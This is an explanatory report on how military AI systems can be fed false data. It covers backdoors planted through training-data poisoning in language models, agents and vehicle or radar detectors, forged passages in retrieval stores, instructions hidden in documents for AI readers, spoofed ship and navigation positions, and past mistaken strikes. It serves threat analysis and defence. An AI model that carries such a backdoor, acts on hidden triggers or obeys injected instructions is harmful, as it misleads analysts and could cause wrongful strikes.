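Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the larger ones generally trained on more text, as is normal. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each set, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

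The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The team measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200, but the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data and 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-weight model's. The second share is more than 20 times as large, but the results were about the same. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. To reach that share for the largest model, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

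The team then trained Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, and hardly at all on how much clean text lay between them.

Fine-tuning is probably the greater risk for a military vendor, because the datasets are smaller and outside contractors often write the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), earlier studies commonly found that tens of poisoned samples were enough during fine-tuning.

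Training on the same poisoned data more times can also strengthen a backdoor. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) tested a method in which a student model learns from a teacher model. With ten poisoned samples, a student with 3 billion weights almost never responded to the trigger after eight passes over the data, but it responded about 67 percent of the time after 16 passes. A student with 7 billion weights reached 27 percent after 16 passes. Engineers often go over a small dataset many times, so ten bad files may do more harm than one would expect from so few.

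The figure of 250 comes from teaching models to produce gibberish, which limits what it shows about other attacks. The team chose gibberish because its effect could be measured during pretraining, before a model becomes an assistant. Gibberish is probably among the easiest things to teach, since any nonsense will do. A model would have to learn something much more specific to place an enemy headquarters in a clinic's basement, in fluent prose and only when someone asks about one district. An analyst would also notice gibberish at once and stop using the tool. The team did not put its pretrained models through the later training that commercial models get, so it doesn't know if the backdoor would have lasted.

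No public experiment seems to have poisoned the pretraining data of a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The commercial models on GenAI.mil are probably much larger.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general does seem to need a share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with otherwise identical clean ones and found that the damage roughly followed

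Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how much dilution helps. If it is 2, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth. If it is 0.5, the damage only falls to a tenth. Halder and colleagues proved that a smooth enough model should give 2, but their measurements gave exponents that were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suspect that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible.

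### A backdoor that runs commands

A year after the gibberish experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each one into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data.

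They tried two kinds of trigger. One was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the user's own request might supply. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the finished agents gave these results:

| Model size (weights) | Success with a company's name in a file path | Success with a planted odd string |
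|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are higher than the success rate on a single try, because the team gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. If every prompt were equally easy, an agent that issued the command on 8 percent of tries would score about 93 percent. The measure still makes sense for this attack, because an agent in daily use gets many tries and the attacker may need only one success. If the agent has an administrator's login, as the Accenture contractor's agent reportedly did on a Pentagon network, a single success could do a lot of damage.

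Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On similar prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of tries. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. The company-name trigger also worked on file paths that had not appeared in the poison. A military equivalent might be the name of a base, which testers could hardly treat as suspicious.

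Hu and colleagues used much more poison than was used in the gibberish experiment, about 500,000 short documents at 0.1 percent. When they cut this to 2,500, the odd string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in a similar run with the full amount. These held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used to reliably produce gibberish. Yet the 2,500 documents rarely produced a harmful command, even with 32 tries.

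That comparison is loose, since the triggers and measures differ and the agents went through further training. The 1.4 percent also comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8 percent. Still, the comparison suggests that 250 poisoned documents may not be enough for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of clean text the same, so they did not test whether this backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text.

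### How poison could reach the data

Both teams put their documents straight into the training set, but a real outsider would first have to get them there. Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that this could be done cheaply. Some large image datasets are just lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can change the picture that later users download. The team estimated that someone could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two such datasets for about $60, and that an attacker might alter up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text that goes into training sets.

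Wikipedia is a small part of what language models read, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training dataset. They examined a route into the rest of the web, the comments that readers leave under articles, and estimated three probabilities:

1. About 3.4 percent of 181,857 sampled pages had comments.
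2. When the team put its own text in place of these comments, 71.9 percent of the insertions survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
3. Of those, 5.5 percent got past the filters that remove junk and low-quality writing.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try to poison about 190,000. A well-funded state could probably do that with automated accounts.

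But 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 documents, since the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also simulated the insertions to avoid harming real sites, where spam protection could lower an attacker's odds of success. Large AI companies use their own filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma's. Advertisements can also put text on other people's pages, but they were useless to the attacker because the crawlers' plain text did not contain them.

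Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence behind it, may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave vendors reason to doubt that later training would fix a poisoned model. The researchers fine-tuned models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and the backdoors tended to persist more in larger models. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment provided little evidence about how an outsider might insert one.

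Results since then vary a lot. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost completely erased simple backdoors from small models. Success fell to zero in a model with 1.5 billion weights and below 5 percent in one with a billion, although triggers designed to last held up much better. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports an intermediate result for programming agents:

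| Stage | 7 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before clean training | 100% | 100% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 40% | 49% |
| After further clean reinforcement learning | 44% | 55% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, did not remove any more of the attack. After both training stages, a version of the attack designed to persist still worked 81 percent of the time in the larger model and 74 percent in the smaller one. These figures come from an early version of the experiment in which some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's, and the overlap may have helped this version of the attack.

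Clean training hardly weakened the backdoor in the command-running agents. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the planted side 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the 19-point gap shrank to 2.6 points. The smallest model retained about 40 percent of the effect, and the two largest retained less than 15 percent.

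The kind of behaviour may explain part of the difference. Instruction training covers many opinions and comparisons, so it can easily shift a mild preference for Boeing. But it may contain nothing about a secret trigger, and so nothing to correct what the model learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because clean examples did erase the simple backdoors from the small models. An army that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own trusted data may well remove a crude backdoor, but it can't count on removing a well-designed one.

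### Detectors trained on military vehicles

Few public experiments use military images, mainly because armed forces don't release their training sets. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, built their own set from 1,456 public images showing 2,438 vehicles in three classes (civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks). They were worried that military developers increasingly start from public datasets and pretrained models, which an adversary might have poisoned.

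An object detector has to find each vehicle in an image, draw a box around it and label its type. The team fine-tuned two well-known detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, for 30 passes over the data. In the poisoned images, they put a small coloured patch in the top left corner and changed the labels to "military truck". The attacker wanted the finished detector to label anything a military truck when the patch was in view.

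For each share of poisoned training data, the table shows the best attack among the nine patch sizes tested. The clean score (F1) combines how many vehicles the detector gets right with how many false reports it makes, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | Best attack success | Clean score of that detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
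| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

These results are poor for an attacker. A buyer who expected a score near 94 and got 71.5 would reject the detector. Even at 20 percent, where the attack almost never worked, the clean score fell by 7 points.

The success rates probably also overstate the patch's effect. The poisoned detectors labelled many vehicles as military trucks even without a patch, often as frequently as with one. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors. Training on hundreds of cars and tanks labelled as trucks may make a detector apply that label too often. The size of the patch made no consistent difference, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the poisoning mostly made the detectors less accurate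 overall and hardly planted a backdoor.

Poisoning that makes a model less accurate in general can still hurt people. A detector that labels civilian cars as military trucks is dangerous even if no enemy controls when the errors happen.

The dataset is also a rough stand-in for real military data. Most of its pictures show vehicles from the ground, where they appear large, whereas drone images show them from above, where they appear small. The team added its patches to the image files digitally and did not photograph real vehicles carrying printed patches.

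### AutoDetect, a program that looks for patches

The same team built AutoDetect to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds roads and trees fairly well but an unfamiliar patch poorly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small area of the picture and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high.

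On the military images, AutoDetect scored 0.941 for the area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a random poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970 on two large sets of everyday photographs. An existing method, PAD, scored 0.902 on the military images but did much worse on the everyday photographs.

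Those scores come from test sets in which half of the images carried a patch. If only 100 images in 10,000 carried one, and AutoDetect caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the clean images, an inspector would have to look through 585 flagged images to find the 90. One person could do that in a day, so the program could still be useful.

AutoDetect's main weakness is detecting small patches. In its normal configuration, it scored 0.503 on everyday photographs with patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which is no better than guessing. A patch of that size also produced the highest success rate against YOLOv10 at a 30 percent share. AutoDetect also checks only pictures, not labels. If false labels caused most of the harm, a bribed labeller could cause the same harm without adding a patch, and AutoDetect would not detect it.

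Liezenga and colleagues did not test the program on physical patches or other patch attacks. They also did not test it on poison that doesn't use a patch, where they expect it to do badly. They did not remove the flagged images and retrain a detector to see if it recovered. The program needs some images that the user knows are clean, although 99 were enough for the military set.

### Radar images

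Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Much of the research uses MSTAR, a public American set of radar images of tanks and other vehicles. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) gives a simple demonstration with eight classes of target from this set. The researchers changed one background pixel in every image so that it revealed the class, and trained a classifier on 6,626 images. The classifier was right on 99.86 percent of test images with the altered pixel, but on only 82.18 percent of clean ones.

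The classifier had learned to use the pixel as a shortcut. The researchers altered all the images and left the labels correct, so this was not a realistic secret attack, but it shows how a test can mislead a buyer. If a vendor tests on images set aside from a poisoned collection, those images contain the same false clue, and the score looks excellent. The buyer would do better to test on images from a different source.

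Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, planted secret triggers in radar images, searching for triggers that work well while changing the image as little as possible. They report that, in tests of six kinds of neural network on MSTAR and a set of ship images, their triggers worked better and changed the images less than five earlier attacks did.

Radar images may suit an attacker who wants to hide changes from inspectors, because they have speckle, a grainy pattern that comes from the way the echoes combine. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a trigger can imitate speckle. Detection methods designed for ordinary photographs then struggle to tell the trigger from the speckle, and may also wrongly flag honest data.

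Hou and colleagues studied data poisoning in federated learning, a case that could matter to allies. In federated learning, several sites train a shared model without showing each other their images. Each site sends only its changes to the model, and a central server combines them. A compromised site can poison its own images, and the server can't inspect them. The researchers propose a defence that compares the sites' changes and gives less weight to suspicious ones. They report fewer successful attacks and better accuracy on clean images than with existing defences.

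To set off such a trigger in wartime, an enemy would have to change the radar echo to produce a precise pattern, perhaps with metal reflectors.

### Why 250 documents worked and 30 percent of images barely did

The gibberish experiment and the TNO experiment differ in almost every respect:

| | Souly and colleagues | Liezenga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a text | Find, outline and name vehicles |
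| Training data | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Fewer than 1,456 images, after pretraining on others |
| Poisoned items | 250 | Fewer than 440 |
| Poisoned share | As little as 0.00016% | 30% |
| Trigger | A phrase just before the gibberish | A patch in the corner of the picture |
| Success means | Any garbled text | One particular wrong answer |

The contrast is much smaller when measured by the number of poisoned items. Thirty percent of all 1,456 images would be 437, but the team kept some images for testing, so it poisoned fewer than that. Both teams therefore planted a few hundred items, and the Dutch detectors were trained on each of theirs up to 30 times. Too little poison is thus an unlikely reason for the weak result.

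The trigger is a more likely explanation. In the poisoned documents, gibberish came directly after the trigger phrase, and language models are trained to predict the next text from the text before it, so the connection was about as easy to learn as possible. A detector mostly classifies a vehicle by the pixels in and around it, but the patch was in the corner of the image, often some distance from the vehicle. The detector would have had to learn that a small square far from a tank changes the tank's label. It was probably easier to fit the false labels by predicting "truck" more often, with or without the patch.

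The measures of success also differ. Any nonsense from a language model counted as a success, while a detector had to give one specific wrong answer. The agents with the command backdoor were language models, but they also had to produce something specific, and they rarely did with a similar quantity of poisoned text.

The attack may also have been weak. TNO adapted BadDet, a 2022 method that had reached 48.5 and 75.7 percent on two sets of everyday photographs at the same 30 percent share. *BadDet+* (2026) criticises existing attacks on detectors as limited in practice, partly because their designers had tested triggers only in fixed positions. Researchers have since found attacks that need less poisoned data. The one in *CIS-BA* (2025) works once the poisoned share exceeds 0.9 percent, or about 14 images in a set the size of TNO's. Nobody seems to have tried it on military vehicles. A vendor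 would be wrong to assume that a military detector can tolerate 30 percent poisoned data.

The poisoned share matters a great deal to anyone who checks the data by hand. If 30 percent of the images have false labels, a careful inspector who checks 20 at random has a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.9 percent do, the inspector would need to check about 330 for a 95 percent chance. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a few hundred million, an inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would probably find none.

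## Tests and field cases of false data fed to systems in use

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait until the vendor trains a new model. False operational data requires no retraining, so an analyst could get a false answer from a forged report five minutes after someone adds it to a retrieval store.

The enemy also controls some of what a working system receives. A drone films whatever is in the field, including decoys like those Chinese forces use in exercises, and a radio intercept contains whatever the enemy chose to transmit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data as one possible reason a targeting system could misidentify a target. Their hypothetical system also reads social media posts by nearby civilians, and an enemy officer can write such posts too.

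False operational data can also end up in the model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes a general set-up in which developers keep fine-tuning a model on data from its everyday use. In such a system, a false report could later become training data if nobody deletes it.

### False documents in a retrieval store

A retrieval store may hold millions of passages, but the language model reads only a few of them for each question. To choose them, the system uses an embedding model, which turns any text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. The system computes one for every passage *T* in advance, and one for each question *Q* when a user asks it. A common way to score a passage is to multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results:

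*S*(*Q*, *T*) = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ

The language model then gets the passages with the highest scores, often the top five. The score reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true. A forger therefore has to write a passage that scores high enough to be included and leads the model to the false answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed how little this takes. Each of their forged passages began with the target question itself, which gave it a high score, followed by about 30 words from GPT-4 that stated the false answer as fact. One announced that Tim Cook had become the head of OpenAI. The team added five such passages for each target question and tested 100 questions per database. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the results were:

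| Source of the database | Genuine texts | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| Web pages (MS-MARCO) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Five passages are less than 0.0002 percent of even the smallest database. A bigger database gave little protection, because a forged passage only has to outrank the best few genuine ones. Both parts of the forgery mattered. On the smallest database, passages with only the question succeeded 3 percent of the time, and passages with only the false statement succeeded 69 percent of the time.

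However, the test conditions favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker supplied five, so the passages given to the model were usually almost all forgeries. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question.

Later tests used more realistic systems. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker, which commercial systems often have. This second model reads the question together with each of 100 candidate passages and picks the best five. In tests on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the reranker cut the success rate of the 2024 attack from 72.6 to 34.8 percent, although nobody had trained it to recognise forgeries.

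The same team then designed a stronger attack. They wrote the passages in a confident, encyclopaedic style and changed about five characters in each to raise its score, which brought the success rate back up to 72.2 percent. With only one forged passage per question, the attack worked 58.6 percent of the time. Choosing which characters to change requires access to the reranker or a similar one, but the attack still succeeded 63 percent of the time without those changes. TrustRAG, a defence that filters the retrieved passages, reduced the full attack's success rate to 48 percent but made the system about five times slower.

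*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports a better result for TrustRAG against the original attack. With five forged passages per question, TrustRAG reduced answers containing the false claim from 96 to 32 in 100. With one forged passage, the number stayed at 60. But many of the defended answers mentioned the claim only to question it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count fell from 35 to 11. Zou and colleagues had people check their results and found little difference, so the scoring method probably matters most for systems with a defence.

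Other published defences may be less effective than their results suggest. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) and found that at least eight used forgeries containing the target question word for word, which makes them easier for a filter to catch. When they deleted the question from the forged passages, the share that one filter missed rose from 19 to 76 percent. Retrieval still picked up 93 percent of the altered passages.

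All these tests start with the forgery already in the store. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, say this starting point is often unrealistic for curated or proprietary collections. On a classified network, a forger without upload rights would need an honest user to upload the forged report.

The tests also include no analysts and no secret sources. An analyst who reads that an enemy headquarters is in a clinic's basement might check intercepts or satellite images of the clinic. A forger can't make his report agree with intelligence he has never seen. But if the forger has stolen a month of prompts, he may know how the staff word their questions.

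### False claims on the open web

Access controls don't protect open sources that anyone can write to. Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, programs that run many web searches and then write a report. These agents kept returning to the same few publicly editable pages, such as Reddit threads. Pages with user-written content made up 17 to 23 percent of the addresses three open-source agents retrieved.

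The team then tried to get an invented name into the reports. To avoid posting false information on the web, they altered the text on its way from the search engine to the agent. Adding as few as 13 words to one page put the name into 38 to 51 percent of reports, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered text.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested whether a lie works better when it looks well supported. They asked ten agents for shopping advice and mixed 770 pages that praised invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real pages. The simplest pages only made the claim, while the most elaborate ones added ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows how often three of the agents recommended an invented brand after seeing it:

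| Model | Bare claim | Claim with false support | False support, but with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |

The false support affected Claude strongly and Kimi hardly at all. The warning helped, but the ten agents still looked up independent evidence about the brand in only about 17 percent of cases. The measure of recommendations is strict, since calling a brand "worth considering" counted as one.

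In a field case from March 2026, a consumer-protection television programme invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings online. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices, according to Bi and colleagues. No comparable case involving a military system is publicly known. An intelligence analyst would presumably check more carefully than someone buying a fitness tracker, but there may be only a handful of pages against which to check a claim about a village at war.

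### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives the user's request and the documents it is working on as one long text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that someone wrote into a document. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. A captured file might contain a line instructing any AI that reads it to leave a certain depot out of its summary. If the AI is an agent that can send messages or change records, the line could instruct it to do either of those instead.

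In Yang and colleagues' tests, planted instructions produced the attacker's answer 67.2 percent of the time without a reranker and 2.4 percent with one. The reranker probably put the instructions far down the list because an instruction is a poor answer to the user's question. The test measured only false answers to questions, so it provides little evidence about agents. Reranking also can't help when a user uploads a file and asks for a summary, as people can on GenAI.mil, because the whole file goes to the model.

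People who check the same document may see nothing wrong. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a large survey of real web pages by Khodayari and colleagues, which found that most of the instructions planted for AI systems were invisible to human readers. A website can also recognise an agent's visit and show it a different page. An analyst who clicks the citation would then see a page that doesn't contain what the agent read.

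### False ship positions and navigation signals

Large ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, mainly to prevent collisions. The messages carry no proof of who sent them. Shore stations, some of them run by volunteers, pass the messages on to public tracking websites, so a forger can either transmit a false message or feed one into a website's data.

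In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the harbour at Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base in the Black Sea. The naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. A few days later, HMS Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. A program that looked for implausible movements might not have flagged the false track, because it resembled a voyage HMS Defender was about to make.

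Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental group SkyTruth, found similar, apparently false tracks for about 100 naval vessels in the year before July 2021. The vessels belonged to more than a dozen European countries, Russia and the United States. In some cases he compared a track with satellite images and found empty sea where the ship should have been. He could not establish who was responsible.

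Satellite-navigation spoofing instead gives the ship or aircraft itself a false position. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, which are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations. The crew may then broadcast the wrong location without knowing it. The Washington research group C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected cases between 2016 and 2018, affecting 1,311 civilian ships, in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria. Many of the ships appeared to be at airports. Armed forces have encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, but they also use commercial data from ships, aircraft and small drones that lack those signals.

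The danger for a targeting system is that it will record a correctly identified target in the wrong place. Suppose spoofing shifts a small drone's reported position by two kilometres while the drone films a rocket launcher. The image is real and the vision model labels it correctly, but the system records the launcher in the next village. Better image recognition would not fix this. Wrong locations have contributed to past strikes on the wrong buildings.

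None of these field cases shows whether any AI system was misled. Only the false positions are public, and armed forces don't disclose how their software processed them. Researchers also don't seem to have published any test in which they fed spoofed positions to a military decision-support system and measured its recommendations. An army could run such a test without much difficulty by replaying the 2021 tracks through its own software, with and without the webcam images, and checking when the software raised an alert.

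### Two reports that copy one post

False reports are more convincing when they seem to confirm each other. Suppose a system starts with a 10 percent estimate, or odds of 1 to 9, that a building is an enemy command post. In past experience, a report of a command post was four times as likely when there was one as when there wasn't, so each report multiplies the odds by four.

Three reports arrive. A drone crew sees antennas on the roof, a local news site writes that officers meet inside, and a daily summary of open sources says the same about the officers. The news site and the summary both took this from a single social media post, which the enemy planted. If the system treats the three reports as independent, it calculates

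(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

or about 88 percent. The result depends heavily on how it counts:

| What the system counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| The drone report, and the two copies as one source | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| The drone report alone | 4 to 9 | 31% |

If the staff examine buildings above 80 percent first, a single post has moved this building to the front of the queue. Spotting the copies would undo less than half of the damage, because the rest comes from treating the original post as honest evidence.

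The problem is older than language models. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) warns that multiplying odds assumes independent reports, and that repetition can otherwise create an "echo chamber". When reports overlap only partly, there is a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a bell curve, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite. If the errors of *k* sources have a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

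*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. Two exact copies have a correlation of 1 and are worth one source. With a correlation of 0.5, two reports are worth about 1.33.

Language models have no fixed formula for weighing repeated reports, so researchers have to measure how repetition affects them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models news reports containing false claims about invented people. When three identical copies under different outlets' names replaced a single report, the share of false claims that Microsoft's phi4 accepted rose from 21 to 90 percent. The share rose from 6 to 71 percent for the small Llama 3.2, and from 64 to 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the Gemini increase could be chance. When a note explained that the copies came from one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, but phi4 still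 accepted 82 percent.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the more reassuring finding that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. The outlets' names may partly explain the disagreement. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three copies to one outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62 percent.

Newer models can follow a rule about copied reports very precisely, but the rule has to suit the evidence. Shao and colleagues told models to count only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases where reports from the same source had independent errors, and their estimates got worse because they discarded useful evidence. An army would make the same mistake if it ignored a second drone pass because it came from the same unit as the first.

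The models in that test knew which source each report came from, but in the command-post example nobody has labelled the news site and the summary as copies. Comparing the texts may not reveal the copying. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. An analyst who checks the ranking with a web search could easily find a third version of the same post. Hershkovitz similarly points out that analysts and AI systems both rely on Wikipedia and other shared references, so the person checking the answer may start from the same false information.

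## Past strikes based on false or outdated target data

Armies kept target lists long before they had AI, and inquiries into mistaken strikes describe how wrong entries got past the people meant to catch them. In the 1999 Belgrade strike, the target's recorded location was wrong from the start. In the 2026 strike in Minab, Iran, the entry was probably correct at first and then went out of date. In the 2008 strike in Azizabad, Afghanistan, an informant may have lied.

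### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, which the CIA had proposed as a target after mistaking it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

The fullest official accounts come from Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official who explained the error to the Chinese government that June, and George Tenet, the CIA's director, who testified to the House intelligence committee in July. The CIA had the arms agency's correct street address, but none of its three maps showed the agency. An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position from known addresses on a parallel street, with a technique soldiers use to locate distant objects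 in open country. The method assumed, roughly, that number 20 on one street would be level with number 20 on the next, but house numbers often don't line up that way. The estimate led to a large building on a satellite image. It was the wrong building, but specialists measured its coordinates precisely, and these went into the target folder.

Planners did check the target against records of protected places, but the military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at its old address across the river. It had moved in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new site. The satellite image showed no flag or sign that would identify an embassy. Staff at the US military's European headquarters also compared the folder's coordinates with a database entry, but an analyst had made that entry from the same target work, so the two matched. Tenet called this process circular.

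Nobody checked the target with someone who knew the street. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told working-level colleagues, but nobody with the authority to stop the strike acted on the doubt. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The agencies that ran the databases set up faster procedures for updating no-strike entries.

China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer cited unnamed NATO officers who said the attack was deliberate, because the embassy was relaying Yugoslav army signals. The American and British governments denied this. An accident seems more likely. Tenet was defending his own agency, but his account is specific and embarrassing to it, and the public case for a deliberate attack rests heavily on anonymous sources.

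### Azizabad, 2008

The Afghan case is the closest of the three to an attack with false data, and the least certain. On the night of 21 August 2008, American special operations troops and Afghan commandos raided the village of Azizabad to find a Taliban commander. They came under fire and called in an AC-130 gunship. The United Nations mission and the Afghan government concluded that the raid had killed about 90 civilians, most of them children. The US military first counted five to seven civilian deaths. After a video of the bodies emerged, it reopened the inquiry under Brigadier General Michael Callan, who found that 33 civilians and 22 militants had died.

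Villagers and Afghan officials said that a local rival had fed the Americans a false tip, and that people in the village had gathered for a memorial ceremony. The Afghan authorities arrested several suspects. But Callan found that the troops had acted on credible intelligence. A Senate committee that studied private security contractors in 2010 also described the gathering as a Taliban meeting, held at the home of a man who supplied guards to a US contractor. The committee documented a murderous feud between him and another supplier of guards, so someone had a motive to lie, but it is still unproven that anyone did.

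If the tip was false, aerial surveillance might not have exposed it, because a memorial attended by armed guards looks much like a meeting of insurgents from above. A video of the crowd would seem to confirm the tip but add little evidence. A useful check, such as asking someone outside the feud why people were coming, would have had to distinguish between the two kinds of gathering. In September 2008 the NATO commander tightened the rules for air strikes, which could reduce the harm from a bad tip but did not make informants more truthful.

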